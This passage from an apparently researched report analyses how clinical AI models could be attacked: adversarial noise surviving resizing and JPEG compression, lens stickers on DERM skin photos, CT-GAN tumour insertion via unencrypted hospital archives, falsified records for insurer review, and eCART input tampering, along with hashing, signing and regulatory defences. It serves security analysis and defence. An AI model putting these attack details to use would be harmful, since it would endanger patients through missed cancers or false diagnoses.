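| Calculated noise | The digital image, attack software, and the model, a substitute or its outputs | The original file, a human reader if the lesion is plainly benign |

Another advantage of false documents is that they can mislead human reviewers as well as software. A clinic that wants approval for a skin substitute could falsely write that conservative treatment had failed, and a clinician reading the file would have no immediate reason to doubt it. Medicare spending on skin substitutes averaged $21,200 per service in 2024, up from $2,300 in 2019, according to figures from KFF, a health policy organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

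WISeR's procedures would help a clinic that falsifies records more than one that attacks the model with repeated queries. One answer every three days allows about 40 attempts in 120 days, after which a new request counts as an initial one, while the one-pixel attack on skin images could take roughly 10,000 queries. But CMS requires each refusal letter to explain the decision in detail, so the clinic learns what the file lacks. This helps an honest clinic find the missing document, but it also tells a dishonest one what to fabricate.

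In many settings, swapping or editing an image is also still easier than adding adversarial noise. Editing has become more attractive since 2019 as image generators have improved, and a fake image of a melanoma could fool an auditor as well as the classifier.

Calculated noise makes most sense where an image model's output decides the result, identity checks work well, and anyone comparing the image with other evidence would notice a visible change. The drug trial comes closer to meeting these conditions than the mole clinic does. Its scans belong to known patients whom doctors examine repeatedly, so swapping a scan or erasing a tumour would be risky. Making each tumour measure slightly smaller would be much harder to notice, and one favourable trial could be worth more than thousands of excisions.

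## What an attacker would need inside a working hospital

In most experiments so far, the researchers had the patient's image or record, could change it freely and passed it to the model themselves. An attacker in a hospital would have to find a point between the patient and the model where they could access and change the data. The change would also have to survive any further processing before the data reached the model.

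### From the camera to the model

England's National Health Service (NHS) routinely uses DERM, a skin-cancer classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, someone photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens and uploads the pictures to an online platform, where the classifier gives a suspected diagnosis. If the diagnosis is benign, the NHS can discharge the patient from the urgent cancer pathway. If it is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

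The table follows a photograph along a path of this kind.

| Where the image is | Who could change it there | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | The patient, the photographer, anyone who handles the lens | It becomes part of the original photograph, and a sticker also affects every later one |
| In a file on the phone or a clinic computer | Anyone who can edit the file, including an intruder | Compression and resizing may weaken it, and a new photograph removes it |
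| On the platform | The platform's administrators, an intruder | Resizing may weaken it |
| In the resized copy that the model reads | The company's engineers, an intruder on its servers | It reaches the model intact |

Suppose the software halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If the attacker's noise raises two of the four by five brightness steps and lowers the other two by five, the average doesn't change and the noise disappears. If it raises all four by five, the whole change survives. Ordinary calculated noise mixes both patterns, so resizing removes part of it.

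JPEG compression, which many cameras and apps use, also removes fine detail first. It describes each block of 64 pixels as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the noise adds a new pattern with a strength of 20. The software rounds that to zero if the step for the pattern is 50, but keeps the pattern if the step is 10.

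An attacker who knows how the software prepares images can account for those steps when calculating how to alter an image, as Wang and colleagues did to defeat a blur. NHS England's description does not cover how DERM resizes or compresses photographs, so an outsider would have to guess.

A lens sticker is usually large and coarse enough to survive both steps, but the picture also has to pass other checks. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes an autonomous skin-cancer service at two hospital sites that first confirmed that each picture was a dermoscopy image and assessed its quality. Those checks might reject a picture with an obvious obstruction, but are less likely to reject one taken through a transparent sticker that leaves the lesion sharp.

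### CT-GAN and the hospital's image archive

A CT scan passes through more systems. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the computer that controls the scanner sends each scan to a central archive, and radiologists and diagnostic software load it from there. An attacker who controls the archive can change any scan in it, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can change only what that radiologist sees. Hospitals usually store scans without compression, so even faint changes would survive.

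With one hospital's permission, the team covertly accessed the network that carries its CT scans and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The scan was readable because the hospital had not effectively encrypted it. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

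Mirsky and colleagues tested false tumours separately, on scans from a free public collection. Their software, CT-GAN, consists of two generative adversarial networks, one that adds lung cancer and one that removes it. It cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks out the centre, then one of the networks fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The network that adds cancer was trained on cubes with large nodules, so it fills the gap with a nodule. The network that removes cancer was trained on cubes with only tiny benign nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue.

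Three radiologists then read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were false. Each false scan therefore had three readings.

| Scans | Radiologists' wrong readings | Screening model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed (30 scans) | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Untouched (20 scans) | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The screening model had won a $1 million competition in 2017. Mirsky and colleagues write that the attack fooled it completely, but in their detailed results the model still found cancer in four of the scans from which they had tried to remove it. They also report a higher success rate for removals than the 90% in these readings.

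The radiologists judged 20 more scans after the team told them about the attack. Added cancers still misled them in 70% of cases, and removed cancers in 90%. (The paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%.) The exact rates are unreliable because the set had only five scans of each kind.

The team made the false scans without using the screening model's gradients or querying it. As with the altered mammograms, the model mostly responded reasonably to false evidence. Somebody who can replace a scan therefore needs much less knowledge of the model than the attackers in the 2018 experiment had, but does need good image-generating software. When the team automatically pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

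### From the blood analyser to the risk score

A laboratory result starts with a blood sample, which someone can contaminate or label with the wrong name. The analyser measures the sample, laboratory software sends the result to the health record, and another connection passes it to the risk model. Laboratory staff can correct a result and database administrators can change one. Ward nurses usually can't do either, but they do enter other inputs, such as breathing rate.

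eCART, a deployed score of this kind, estimates the risk that an adult on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Its maker, AgileMD, says it uses up to 97 variables. According to documents from its FDA clearance in June 2024, reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, eCART ignores readings that come straight from a monitor until a health professional has confirmed them. This should stop many absurd values, but a plausible false value may pass, and the rule can't stop someone from altering a value after it is confirmed.

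New measurements also limit how long a false one can affect a patient's score. eCART calculates a new score whenever staff record a vital sign. In the manufacturer's test on patients admitted in 2023 and 2024, eCART produced 21.5 million scores over 205,946 hospital stays, or about 104 per stay. A false breathing rate would probably affect only a few scores before a nurse took a new reading. A false laboratory value could affect scores until the next blood test. To hide a patient's decline for a whole day, an attacker might have to alter many entries or control the connection that supplies eCART with data.

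The method of attack also depends on the type of model. Sun and colleagues used gradients to attack a neural network, but eCART is a gradient boosted machine, which typically adds up the results of many small decision trees. (The "gradient" in the name refers to how developers train it.) One tree might test whether the breathing rate is above 24, so raising the rate from 20 to 23 wouldn't change that tree's output, but raising it from 24 to 25 would. The score therefore moves in jumps and has no useful gradient with respect to the input. An attacker could still try different values and watch the score, or calculate the attack on a substitute neural network.

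A missing alert would not necessarily look suspicious. In the same test, only 48.8% of the scores from the 24 hours before a death or a move to intensive care reached the moderate alert level. Most patients had several scores in that time, so the share of patients who triggered no alert was probably smaller than the share of scores below that level. Of the scores that did reach it, only 8.9% were followed by either event within a day.

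### What each part of an attack costs

| Cost | Published figures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 13 minutes for the universal tissue pattern, 26 hours for each CT-GAN network | The time to write and test the software |
| A substitute model | None known for a commercial clinical model | The cost of suitable images and the chance that an attack transfers |
| Queries | Roughly 10,000 for a one-pixel attack on one skin image | The limits that real services set |
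| Access to hospital systems | None known | How many hospitals are as exposed as the one in the CT-GAN test |
| Being caught | None known | How often hospitals detect small changes to images or records |

Computation is the easiest requirement to meet. Both times are for a single graphics card, and an attacker has to do the work only once before altering many images.

Queries can cost far more. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, gives DERM's price as £30 per referral. If every query needed its own referral, 10,000 queries would cost £300,000, and somebody would surely notice so many referrals for the same mole. The one-pixel attack also needs the model's probabilities, but the only DERM output mentioned in the guidance is a suspected diagnosis.

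An attacker could avoid most queries by training a substitute model on public skin images, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well attacks on such a model transfer to DERM. The transfer experiments suggest that transfer depends heavily on the two models' starting weights and training images.

The CT-GAN test shows that one hospital was vulnerable in the late 2010s, but not how hard it typically is to gain access. Insiders already have access, and Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to internal threats. But an insider risks prosecution and the loss of a job and professional licence, and the hospital's logs may show who opened or changed a file.

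### When altering the input makes sense

An intruder who can alter images in a hospital's systems may also be able to alter the written report. Changing "melanoma" to "benign" in the report takes a few keystrokes and works whether a doctor or a model made the diagnosis, so the intruder would have little reason to add calculated noise to the images.

Altering the image has one advantage over falsifying the report, because a doctor who looks at the original image again may discover that the report is false. CT-GAN changes the scan itself, so everyone who opens it later sees the same false tumour. Faint noise doesn't change what a doctor sees, so it would be useful to an intruder only where nobody checks the image and the intruder can't change the report.

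Some authorised users control only the input. For example, a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer's classifier cannot edit the classifier's answer, so it would have to alter the photograph to change the result. The clinic doesn't need to break into anything, so encrypting the connection would not stop it.

Such a user can usually change less than the researchers could. A patient or nurse may have to take the picture inside the company's app and be unable to edit the file. The lens, the lighting and the skin are then the easiest things to change.

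An authorised user has little to gain from entering false data into eCART. A nurse could enter a false breathing rate to prevent an alert, but the alerts are only advisory, so the nurse could ignore one instead.

### What autonomous use changes

DERM is going live in all 18 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) in South East England from autumn 2026, in addition to the 25 trusts that already use it. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rollout will cover another nine million people. The company says DERM is the only AI certified to discharge patients on its own.

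Under this arrangement, a dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. An attack that makes a harmless mole look malignant wastes the dermatologist's time, but the dermatologist can correct the error. No clinician has to look at a lesion that DERM labels benign, so a melanoma that an attack disguises as benign gets no second opinion. The patient's main protection is the advice to come back if the lesion changes.

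eCART has a milder form of this weakness. An alert brings staff to the patient, while a falsely low score prompts nobody to check it. But nurses continue to see the patient, whatever the score.

An attack on one patient would be hard to detect from DERM's results, because one more missed melanoma would look like an ordinary error. NICE reports that about 6% of urgent skin referrals prove to be cancer, and Stanciuc reports the company's own figure that DERM finds about 98% of cancers. On those figures, 1,000 referrals would include about 60 cancers, and DERM would miss about one of them without any attack.

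A sticker that pushed every photograph towards "benign" would be easier to detect. Suppose a clinic uses five phones equally and DERM discharges 30% of patients. If a sticker on one phone raised that phone's discharge rate to 90%, the clinic's overall rate would rise to 42%. That might prompt an investigation, and comparing the phones would quickly reveal the cause. A smaller effect would be harder to spot because discharge rates ordinarily differ between clinics. The two sites in the HealthDay report discharged 31% and 25% of patients autonomously.

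A second reader lowers the risk from calculated noise, and NHS England recommends that new sites consider starting with one. They can move to autonomous use once they are confident in their local practice. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, starting with a second reader helps staff learn to take good pictures and understand which patients to exclude. This is sensible preparation for ordinary errors, but it doesn't test whether DERM resists deliberate attacks. For patients with black or brown skin, both NICE and NHS England want a health professional to review the result throughout the three-year evidence period, because there is less data on DERM's accuracy for these patients.

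The path from camera to model may also become less controlled. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version that makes autonomous decisions from ordinary smartphone photographs, without a dermoscope. The company expects providers to use it in pharmacies and community settings as well as in clinics. More people would then handle the cameras, and the pictures would vary more, which could make a deliberate change harder to tell from a poor photograph.

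The NHS has commissioned an independent comparison of DERM with usual care. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* study, which was still being set up when last described, will use routine records from at least 200,000 patients in up to 16 trusts to examine efficiency, safety and accuracy across skin tones. It should give much better estimates of how often DERM misses cancer in ordinary use, but routine records can't measure the worst result an attacker could produce.

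### Shared models, local differences and updates

When dozens of hospitals use one classifier, an attack that works in one may work in all of them. The same problem arises when different companies build their products on the same foundation model.

Differences between hospitals make an attack harder. Two hospitals may use different cameras or fill gaps in their records in different ways, so a perturbation calculated for one may fail in the other. An outsider may also not know which version of the model is running. This protection is limited. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) publicly lists eCART as version 5, released in July 2024. An attacker can use the version number to learn when a model has changed, though not to learn its parameters. An attacker could also calculate one perturbation over several likely versions, as Wang and colleagues did with foundation models.

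DERM does not update itself, so the NHS knows it is using the same model it tested. This also means that a successful attack will keep working until the company releases a new version.

Regulators have tried to make updates faster. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a manufacturer can agree planned changes to an AI device in advance, rather than making a new submission for each one. Faster updates help only if the new model resists the old attack. Attacks can transfer between similar networks, which suggests that retraining the same design may not be enough.

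### What hashing can and cannot stop

Finlayson and colleagues proposed giving images a digital fingerprint called a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing one pixel produces a completely different code. If the camera calculates the code when it takes the picture, software can calculate it again just before the model reads the file and compare the two codes to confirm that the file has not changed.

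A code stored beside the image gives little protection, because an attacker who replaces the image can replace the code too. The device therefore has to sign it:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(H(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image file, $H(x)$ is its hash, $k$ is a secret key kept inside the camera or scanner, and $s$ is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with $k$ can make a valid one.

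Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect an attack like theirs is to have the scanner digitally sign each scan. The standard file format for medical scans can already hold signatures, and some suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but the team had not seen it used in a hospital archive. A hospital that checks signatures would still need a policy for scans without a valid one. Some will come from old scanners that can't sign, and refusing to read those scans could delay treatment.

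Resizing or compressing an image changes its hash, so the software has to check the original first and then prepare the model's copy somewhere the attacker can't reach. Hashing offers no protection if the attacker controls the checking software.

A valid signature also proves only that the device recorded the image, not that it accurately shows the patient's mole. A camera will sign a photograph taken through a patch on its lens, a photograph of another patient's mole, or a photograph of a screen showing an altered image. A signed health record would likewise preserve a false blood pressure that someone had typed in. To find a patch, a clinic would have to inspect the lens or regularly photograph a test card of known appearance.

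### What regulators require

US law requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, to provide updates and to list the software components they use. The FDA's final cybersecurity guidance explains what evidence the agency expects in an application. These requirements mostly concern the security of the device and its connections, so they are more relevant to an intruder than to a clinic that submits a misleading photograph.

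The FDA addressed evasion more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists model evasion and data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider. An FDA agenda places the final version on the B-list, which is for lower-priority documents, and the agency appears not to have published it by mid-2026. Even the final guidance would not be binding.

Some of the models in the earlier examples may fall outside these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that health care uses AI for financial and administrative purposes too, and that the FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications as medical devices. Software that decides whether an insurer will pay for a mole's removal is probably not in that subset.

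In England, NICE allows the NHS to use DERM only if it has approval under NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which include technical security. NICE also asks for regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

The most explicit legal requirement is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack, so technical standards or regulators will have to define what is sufficient.

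These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply to most AI-enabled devices on 2 August 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper. An amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cooley) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The date for AI in medical devices is now 2 August 2028, as the industry association MedTech Europe had reported from the provisional agreement. The EU's existing device rules already require manufacturers to manage information-security risks.

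The requirement may change again before it applies. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices.

Article 15 also refers to resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. This phrase clearly covers someone who breaks into a hospital's image archive. It less clearly covers a clinic or patient who is authorised to submit a photograph but puts a sticker on the lens, although the later reference to misleading inputs could be read to include them.
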